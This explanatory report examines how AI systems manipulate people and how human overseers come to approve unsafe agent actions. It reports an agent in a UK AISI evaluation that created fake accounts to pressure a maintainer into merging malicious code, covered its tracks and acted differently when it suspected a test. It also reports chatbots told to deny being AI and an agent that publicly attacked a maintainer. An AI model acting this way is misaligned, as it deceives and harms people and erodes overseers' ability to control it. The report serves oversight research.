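A fraudster who spends weeks winning one person's trust has less time for everyone else. AI systems remove much of that limit, because one system can hold many conversations at once, in many languages and at any hour. Criminals already use them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from compounds in South-East Asia that run long romance and investment frauds. Many were trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

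None of the insiders described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. They said forced labour was still cheaper and senior staff took over when it was time to take the money. But 87% of one division of about 300 people did the earlier work of finding targets and building trust, which is mostly scripted text.

An AI system might manipulate a gatekeeper because a person told it to, or because manipulation helped with another task. Experiments with volunteers mostly measure how well a model manipulates when instructed to. Evidence about unprompted manipulation is much more limited and comes from safety tests and a few incidents.

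### A week of messages

To see whether an AI system could build trust on its own, Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment with 22 volunteers, mostly from one university's community. Each volunteer chatted with a university employee who had received six hours of training and with an AI system built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was instructed to deny being an AI. The researchers told the volunteers that they would chat with two people and that the study was about how people form relationships online.

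Both partners followed a week-long plan based on fraudsters' playbooks but kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic. The volunteers texted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to the volunteers afterwards.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. Ten volunteers (46%) installed it for the AI, compared with four (18%) for the human partners. The volunteers also trusted the AI more overall, most clearly in emotional trust and sense of connection. The difference in how reliable each partner seemed could be due to chance.

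The difference between ten volunteers complying with the AI and four with the human is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Everyone met both partners, so only those who complied with just one of them are evidence of which was more persuasive. In the case most favourable to the AI, all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, which leaves six who complied with the AI alone. A split that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and any smaller overlap would make chance a more likely explanation. The requests also differed, because the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app.

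Ten of the 32 people who started the experiment also dropped out, because of the time it took or a lack of interest. People who lose interest in their chat partners are probably harder to influence, so the 46% may be too high. Gressel and colleagues point out that the human partners were beginners. Real fraudsters have months of practice and often work under threat, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI can outdo a professional con artist.

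The finding about trust is more convincing. The AI may have won volunteers' trust by paying them more attention, without any special skill at persuasion. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". A manipulator would still benefit from this trust, since victims of long frauds also take patience and kindness as signs of honesty.

The deception about identity mostly held up. A few volunteers had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues gave the same kind of instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and repeatedly asked them whether they were an AI. All three denied it every time, so asking a suspected AI whether it is one is not a reliable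 check.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers had clearly picked up a real difference. They may have needed only a reason to look for it. The experiment didn't test whether an early warning would have stopped them from installing the app.

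### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

A model can try to manipulate people without succeeding, so it makes sense to count attempts and effects separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) does this for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. The paper defines manipulation as influence that weakens or bypasses a person's capacity to reason, whereas honest persuasion leaves the person free to weigh the evidence. Its nine experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

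Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how they would divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden aim of moving them towards one option. In one version, Gemini had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, it had the same aim but no prescribed tactics, and it had instructions not to deceive anyone. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

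An AI judge checked Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a goal.

The effects on participants varied by subject.

| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
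|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of Gemini changed more people's beliefs | More people agreed to sign a petition, but donations did not clearly differ |
| Finance | Both versions changed more people's beliefs, and the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening existing ones | More people staked bonus money, but requests to see an adviser did not clearly differ |
| Health | Only the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences, and the other version strengthened fewer than the cards did | No clear difference |

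In public policy, the version that used manipulative tactics more than three times as often was not measurably better at changing beliefs or behaviour. The groups averaged about 1,100 people for each subject, so a large difference would probably have shown up. The number of manipulative phrases in a transcript is therefore a poor guide to whether the person reading them was influenced.

Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to shift toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Participants' resistance might also have led Gemini to use guilt, rather than the other way round.

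The low figures for health are hard to interpret. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. But Gemini may also have looked weak partly because the health cards it was compared with, which took the form of reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so a model that seems harmless in one test could be more persuasive on another subject or with another population.

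A bigger limitation is that the experiments had no comparison group that chatted with an assistant without a hidden aim. They show that a one-sided conversation often changes more minds than one-sided cards, but that may be because a conversation is more engaging, whether or not it is manipulative. The warning experiment by Smith and colleagues has the same limitation, because its chatbot always had a hidden aim. Akbulut and colleagues are careful to call their measure "persuasive efficacy" instead of manipulative efficacy.

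In large experiments, factual detail did more to persuade people than using a bigger model or tailoring messages to the individual. This is good news if the facts are true and the listener can check them. If she can't check them, a long list of specific claims works like the fake account balance on a fraudster's website.

### Models against paid human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with people who could earn a bonus by being persuasive. Most of the 1,242 people recruited online took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and the most accurate could win £10. Some took it alone, while others had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

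Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. But people often choose wrong answers without being persuaded, so the more useful comparison is with those who took the quiz alone.

| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the truth | Correct answers when the partner argued for a falsehood |
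|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

By this measure, Claude's false arguments did about twice as much damage as the humans' (15.1 points against 7.8). Claude was also more helpful than humans when it argued for the truth. But it was only slightly better at winning agreement in those cases, and that advantage was no longer clear once the researchers left out the easiest questions. A rule against persuasive AI would therefore block some good advice as well as bad.

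Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each further question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. The humans stayed about equally persuasive throughout. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they saw that the AI was unreliable. That is plausible, since Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and quiz takers would sometimes have known it was wrong.

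The quiz results don't show that people grow immune to AI persuasion after a few exchanges. A long fraud may consist of weeks of true and pleasant conversation, with lies about things the victim can't check, which is very different from a series of quiz questions whose answers the victim half knows. Liu and colleagues ran a second study with DeepSeek v3, and they report that an AI's advantage over human persuaders depends on the model and on whether it is telling the truth. The models in both studies date from 2024, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

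About 91% of the people paired with Claude realised it was an AI, so disclosure alone would probably not have protected them. They may have taken its confident style as a sign of knowledge. Claude's messages averaged 29 words, compared with 13 for the human persuaders, and used harder vocabulary.

### What the volunteers could not do

The participants in these experiments came from a university community or from online recruitment services, and they were not acting as part of their jobs. They had no rule to enforce, and no manager or auditor would ask them to explain their decision. Participants in the DeepMind experiments could lose at most a bonus of a few dollars. A professional gatekeeper has more reason to be careful, but she may also be busier and may have approved a hundred similar requests that week without trouble.

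The experiments also removed independent checks. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools, and said they would exclude anyone who used them. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window, because a quick search would have shown that the charities in the policy experiment didn't exist. Both teams had good reasons for these restrictions, but the results may overstate how much influence a model would have over someone who can open another tab or ask a colleague.

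The researchers only partly tested forewarning. They told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Claude's false arguments still lowered their accuracy by 15 points. Because every quiz taker with a partner got this mild warning, we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it, or how much better a blunt warning would have worked.

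To measure how professionals respond when they are accountable for their decisions, researchers would have to test them on decisions like those they make at work, with their usual tools, colleagues and workload. They would also need to include plenty of honest requests, because otherwise a gatekeeper who refuses everything would look perfect.

### Several voices from one system

A person who would resist one adviser may give way when several agree. Most of Milgram's participants refused to continue after seeing two others refuse, and apparent agreement among advisers can similarly lead a gatekeeper to say yes. An AI system can easily supply that agreement, either openly as a panel of assistants or by posing as several people.

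How far a reviewer should defer to a panel of AI advisers depends on whether the advisers make separate mistakes. Suppose she thinks a software change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and asks one adviser that is right 80% of the time. If it calls the change safe, she should raise her estimate that the change is safe to 80%. If three such advisers call it safe and their errors are independent, she should raise her estimate to more than 98%. But if all three run on the same model and make the same errors, the second and third add no information and her estimate should stay at 80%, though she will probably still feel outnumbered.

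In July 2026 an AI agent used several false identities to pressure a real software maintainer during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on a simulated network, spread across seven models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

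In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake accounts and used them to urge one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure environment, and the maintainer refused to approve it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

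The method resembles the pressure on Lasse Collin before he handed part of XZ Utils to Jia Tan, except that here we know that one AI system controlled all the fake accounts. Unlike the volunteers, the maintainer was responsible for the project, had access to the code, and had other people looking at it. The refusal is therefore encouraging, but it is a single case. All the unsanctioned activity lasted about four days, whereas Jia Tan had sent Collin useful work for months before the complaints began. The institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

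### Did anyone tell the model to do it?

Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. UK AISI says the agent was trying to complete the challenge and that deception emerged as a by-product. In the romance experiment, by contrast, the AI was instructed to lie about what it was, and in the DeepMind experiments the model was given a hidden aim.

The behaviour was not entirely spontaneous either. The task was to break into a network, so the model was already looking for weaknesses to exploit, and its instructions did not rule out using the internet against real people. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up also led the model to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, which might have pushed it to try something extreme. But the institute found the same behaviour in some runs where the model had everything it needed, so the mistake can't fully explain it.

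The nine runs out of 43 do not measure a rate of manipulation, because they include several kinds of unsanctioned action and most of the activity came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not fully independent, since one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

Mythos 5 may have thought that the maintainer was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by running simulated versions of the original challenge. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

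The attacks that Mythos 5 identified as harmful when asked directly are hard to explain as an honest misunderstanding. If it had attacked only because it believed no real people were involved, it should have held back where it could tell that an attack would harm real people. But the direct question may have led it to consider the harm more carefully than it had during the task, so it may not have taken the harm into account when it attacked.

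At least one case has also occurred outside a test. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. How far the agent acted unprompted depends on the instructions and character its owner had given it. This made little difference to the maintainer, who had done his job by refusing and could not have expected to be publicly attacked for it.

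### Why newer models attacked less

Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when the institute repeated the scenario, and their output more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

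If training made the models less willing to attack people, they should behave just as well in ordinary use, but if they held back because they suspected that someone was grading them, they might behave worse when they didn't suspect it. Both explanations could be partly true, and a lower attack rate in a test that the model recognises doesn't show how much each contributed.

Suspicion of a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 justified attacking by reasoning that its targets were simulated, while the newer models voiced suspicion more often and attacked less. A model that suspects a test may attack because it believes nobody involved is real, or hold back because it believes it is being watched. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that everything is simulated. Good behaviour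 calls for similar caution, and the most useful comparison would be between models in situations they have no reason to think are tests.

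## Which conditions carry over to people who supervise AI systems?

The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code had never agreed to supervise the model. Overseers deal with AI systems as part of their job, often all day, and usually face no attempt to manipulate them. Some of the conditions behind frauds, conversions and false confessions are routine in that work, while others are rare.

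### Three overseer jobs

Some overseers approve an agent's actions one at a time. The agent stops before a step, shows a command or a short description, and waits for a yes or no. Companies that build agents have tried to limit how often this happens. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, works on sensitive sites such as email only while someone watches, and refuses some high-risk tasks. It also warns that approving every action is already proving difficult.

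Other overseers review finished work, such as a program, a report or a suggested diagnosis. They have more time than someone answering a prompt, but they have more to read, and they often didn't see how the agent produced the work.

A much smaller group decides whether to release a model, who gets access to it, and what data and tools it can reach. These people make such decisions rarely, rely on others' reports, and can face strong commercial pressure. The recent studies discussed here concern approval and review, so conclusions about release decisions rest on older cases, such as bank boards and hospital wards, and are less certain.

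With coding agents, the user is often the only overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this person is trying to get a task done while also judging whether each step is safe. Unlike a bank employee who holds a customer's suspicious payment, a programmer who stops her agent delays her own work.

### The conditions compared

In the table below, the evidence column refers to the settings where researchers originally studied each condition. The last column is a judgement about overseers.

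| Condition | Where it appeared | Strength of evidence | Does it hold for overseers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Long frauds, residential workshops, interrogations | Moderate, mostly surveys and case histories | Depends on the workplace |
| Fatigue | Interrogations, approval prompts | Good for sleep loss, moderate for long runs of approvals | Likely for workload, weak for sleep deprivation |
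| Incremental commitment | Long frauds, recruitment, Milgram's experiments | Small effect in two-request experiments, suggestive in longer cases | Likely, as repeated small approvals |
| Trust or attachment | Long frauds, recruitment, a week of chatting with an AI | Good for recruitment, moderate elsewhere | Likely for trust in a good record; attachment depends on the job |
| Authority | Milgram's experiments, nurses, Heartland | Strong, though compliance varied widely | Likely when it comes from managers |
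| Cost of refusal | Milgram's experiments, nurses, XZ Utils | Moderate, because it usually came with other pressures | Likely, often as a delay to one's own work |
| Uncheckable evidence | Fake account balances, interrogations, Project Alpha | Strong, including randomized experiments | Likely |
| Minimization | Interrogations | Mixed | Possible but untested |
| Urgency | Frauds, the nurses' telephone call | Weak, because researchers rarely tested it alone | Depends on deadlines |
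| Secrecy | Long frauds | Weak, mostly interviews with victims | Depends on confidentiality rules |

### Many small approvals

Repeatedly approving actions is the part of an overseer's work that most resembles being drawn into a long fraud or a cult. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and many ordinary users stop answering permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed these prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

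For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse.

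Habit and incremental commitment can both lead to this pattern. Someone acting from habit has stopped looking at the request, while someone influenced by incremental commitment looks but agrees partly because she agreed to something slightly smaller before. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is evidence of habit, since the inserted command was not a slightly larger version of the previous one.

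Some evidence suggests that overseers also grant more power step by step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. This could be reasonable, because a tool that has worked well hundreds of times has given its users much better grounds for trust than a fraudster's small early payouts do.

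Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had changed how they supervised rather than stopped supervising. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical details (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), so more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users stopped more dangerous actions.

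Fatigue can't explain every bad approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant handling a day's email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. People who reviewed every action one at a time approved 40% of these seven. They spent less than two and a half minutes on the whole task, so they had little time to get tired.

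Participants approved 94% of the actions the task required, so they weren't just clicking "yes". Some of the out-of-scope actions they approved were harmless. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate for out-of-scope actions falls to 32%. The study shows that people can make this mistake when fresh, but not how often they would make it with their own messages, because participants had nothing to lose in a simulation.

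Another group in the same study wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Given the choice of "allow", "ask" or "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions. Part of the increase may have arisen because stricter people chose "never" and so were not asked. But even counting automatic blocks, 60% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" felt they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, so the comparison with the other participants is not entirely fair.

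### Relying on the system for the facts

An overseer often learns what an agent has done from the agent itself. She is in a similar position to an investor who reads a balance on a fraudster's website, except that usually nobody is trying to deceive her. In experiments, false evidence made innocent people much more likely to confess, and an honest mistake could mislead an overseer just as badly if she can't check it.

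Sometimes an approval prompt leaves out information the overseer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an overseer may not be able to judge an action from the action alone. Sending a file, for example, can be routine or a serious leak depending on what the agent put in it ten steps earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks the same whatever the script contains.

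Reviewers of finished work have more evidence to judge by, but they can still mistake a passed test for proof. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who could program in Python six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

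Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Fixing a fault takes time, so this difference does not show that slower reviewers catch more. Skill seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

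Mitchell and colleagues worry that long use of AI will erode the skills that good oversight needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better a machine works, the less practice its operators get at taking over. If overseers need programming skill to find hidden faults, those who stop programming may get worse at reviewing. The Python experiment lasted one session, so it could not show whether anyone's skill declined.

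A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after one in which the checks had openly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the drop needs confirming. If it is real, an overseer who has just seen an agent fail may go back to trusting it after one success.

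Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested it in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a random half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much the training helped.

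Experience can reduce a supervisor's vulnerability, but it doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The initial run of correct suggestions works a little like a fraudster's first payout, although the experiment had no comparison group without that run.

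Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers paid by the task, who judged things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker effects or none. A professional overseer therefore may not do as badly as a volunteer, but the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

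There is therefore a strong argument that overseers will rely too much on what a system tells them, but we can't derive a single failure rate from it. Many overseers already know the risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% of respondents expressed doubt about what agents claimed to be doing. Doubt is useful when it leads someone to look at the actual changes, and 74% said they did this by hand.

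It is less clear whether minimization carries over. Suspects take it as a hint of a lighter punishment, and an overseer faces no punishment of that kind. But if an agent described a permanent deletion as "tidying up", the overseer might think the consequences were minor. This could happen without the agent intending it, since people use the same phrase for harmless clean-ups. Researchers would have to show overseers the same action with different descriptions to find out whether the wording matters.

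### Workload, managers and the cost of refusing

Supervising AI tires many of the people who do it. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time American workers. Those whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) adds that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

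These are self-reports, and Boston Consulting Group sells advice on how companies should use AI. People in demanding jobs may also be given more AI to oversee, so the job itself may explain some of the fatigue. The survey also didn't test whether tired workers approved more bad output, although some respondents said they made more small mistakes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written code, lists reviewers' fatigue and automation bias among the subjects that still need controlled research. The survey and the drop among Anthropic's testers make it likely that workload matters, but nobody has measured the effect well.

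Managers can add to the workload without asking anyone to approve anything unsafe. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that some organisations reward employees for their AI use and the output it produces. An employee whose bonus depends on output gives up some of that output each time she stops to check. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said, "I'm not going to read anything," when describing a piece of work due in three hours.

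A manager can also press for a particular approval, as Heartland's chief executive did. No study has directly tested how this pressure affects AI overseers, so the case rests on the nurses, the bank and Milgram's experiments. The case is still strong, because overseers also have bosses, careers and colleagues, and a product launch gives a boss a reason to want approval.

An AI system has no rank, but an overseer may still judge its work by the seniority of the colleague who submits it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), reviewers each rated four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the author appeared to be a junior or a very senior engineer, and whether the code was labeled as written with AI. The author's seniority biased the ratings, but the AI label did not.

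Refusing takes effort even when nobody is angry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. They faced no boss, deadline or argument, so a little inconvenience was apparently enough to deter some corrections. An overseer who rejects an agent's work may have to explain the fault, wait for a new version and check that too.

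### Conditions that depend on the workplace

Some overseers are much more isolated than others. A programmer working alone at home may be the only person who sees an approval prompt, while a company with good code review has a colleague look at every change. In both cases, the agent lacks the control that hosts at the Unification Church's workshops had over whom their guests talked to. Deciding alone can still make a mistake harder to notice, but the overseer can usually end the isolation by messaging someone.

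Urgency also depends mostly on the employer. A fraudster invents a deadline to stop his victim from checking, but an overseer's deadline is usually real, which makes it harder to dismiss. Warning her about false urgency won't help if the customer expects the software by five o'clock. But many agents work in the background for an hour or more, and a person who has waited that long can often wait another ten minutes.

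AI companies have good reasons to keep trade secrets, security weaknesses and customers' data confidential. Secrecy becomes dangerous when it keeps an overseer from consulting someone with no stake in the outcome. The danger depends more on whether anyone who knows can object than on how many people know. Someone deciding on a confidential release, for example, may be able to discuss it only with people working towards the same launch. This is more like Heartland, where the second approver reported to the man who wanted the transfer, than like a fraud in which the victim tells nobody.

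Attachment takes time and conversation, so it is unlikely to affect someone who spends three seconds on a prompt. It is more plausible for a tester who talks with one system for months. In one small experiment, volunteers came to trust an AI chat partner within a week, but they thought it was human. A 2022 case shows that someone can also form a strong bond with a system they know is an AI.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

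Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, would produce discriminatory or hateful language. While they were discussing religion, LaMDA began to talk about its rights and personhood, and he pursued the subject. In another conversation it changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

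Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. He and a collaborator presented evidence to Google, where two senior staff members looked into the claim and rejected it. In June 2022 Google put him on paid leave and he took his case to the press. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, reported that AI researchers almost unanimously thought he was wrong. Google said it had put him on leave for leaking confidential information and for provocative acts such as trying to hire a lawyer. Lemoine countered that LaMDA had asked him to find an attorney and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google dismissed him that summer for breaching its confidentiality policy (Bove, 2023).

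Within about nine months, Blake Lemoine, whose job was to look for faults in Google's LaMDA, became its public advocate, even though he had studied computer science and knew he was talking to a language model. He seems to have sincerely believed what he said rather than merely complied, because he risked his job for it. The change could have happened without anyone planning it, since Google had built LaMDA to hold a convincing conversation on almost any subject.

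We can't tell from Lemoine's case alone how often this happens, because other people at Google also talked to LaMDA, and those it didn't persuade weren't in the newspapers. We also can't tell what changed his mind. He may already have been inclined to see a mind in such a system, or he may have been moved by its arguments and not by any attachment to it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have needed to ask him and other testers about their views before they started.

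Lemoine was a tester with no power to release LaMDA, and the senior staff who assessed his evidence were not persuaded, so the case is also not an example of a gatekeeper letting a system out. His belief by itself was not a failure of oversight either, because companies need testers who report surprising behaviour, including behaviour that raises moral questions. The concern for oversight is that someone who sees himself as a system's representative may find it hard to judge its faults.

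### Conditions that rarely apply

Police can hold a suspect for many hours, keep him awake and threaten him with prison. An overseer can usually stop work, sleep on a decision and talk to her family. She may fear losing her job, but not going to prison. Tiredness can still matter, since some engineers make decisions at three in the morning when a system breaks down, but their conditions are much milder than an all-night interrogation.

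It would therefore be wrong to apply anything like a false-confession rate to overseers. But the effect of false evidence doesn't depend on custody. The students who signed confessions in the computer-crash experiment had slept normally and could leave the building afterwards. So uncheckable evidence is likely to carry over to overseers, even though most of the pressure in a police station is not.

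### How repeated attempts add up

An overseer who nearly always refuses can still fail eventually if she gets enough bad requests. Suppose each attempt to win an improper approval has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. She withstands one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

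1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 4%, the chance of at least one success in 17 attempts is 1 − 0.96^17, or about 50%. Over 50 attempts, it rises to about 87%. A 96% refusal rate therefore isn't enough if a single approval can do lasting damage.

The 4% is only an illustration. It is close to the share of Barker's workshop guests who were still members two years later, but those guests were deciding how to live and had no duty to refuse anyone. The true figure for overseers could be far higher or far lower. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, though nobody was pressing them to. A specialist who reviews one release a year, with a week to think and a team to consult, might resist almost any pressure.

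Real attempts are not independent either, partly because overseers differ. Suppose half of them never give in and the other half give in 8% of the time. The average is still 4%, but 50 attempts on one randomly chosen overseer would succeed at least once about 49% of the time, rather than the 87% expected if every overseer gave in 4% of the time. If each attempt goes to a new randomly chosen overseer and one approval from anyone is enough, the chance is 87% again.

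One attempt can also affect the next. A refusal may put the overseer on her guard, as a visible failure seemed to do briefly for the Python programmers, and make later attempts less likely to succeed. But she may also get tired, or the person behind the attempts may learn from each refusal, which would make success more likely. The simple formula leaves out these effects, so its result can be too high or too low.

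Reporting makes an especially large difference. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of succeeding, and after each failure there is a 20% chance that the overseer reports it and her employer shuts the system down. Each attempt then has a 19.2% chance (20% of 96%) of leading to a shutdown. The chance that the system succeeds before it is shut down is 4 divided by 23.2, or about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. Without reporting, that chance would approach 100% as the attempts continued.

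### Where the analogy fails

Most fraud victims and suspects have no reliable record of what happened to them, while an organization using an AI system can log every command and message. Overseers can also pause the system, ask a colleague and return to the decision later. No one can rerun an interrogation without the lie about the evidence, but overseers can rerun the same model in the same situation with one fact changed to see what it does, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

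Overseers don't always get to use these advantages. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs, which suggests that many found their current ones inadequate. Logs also help only if someone reads them, and 42% of the same group said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

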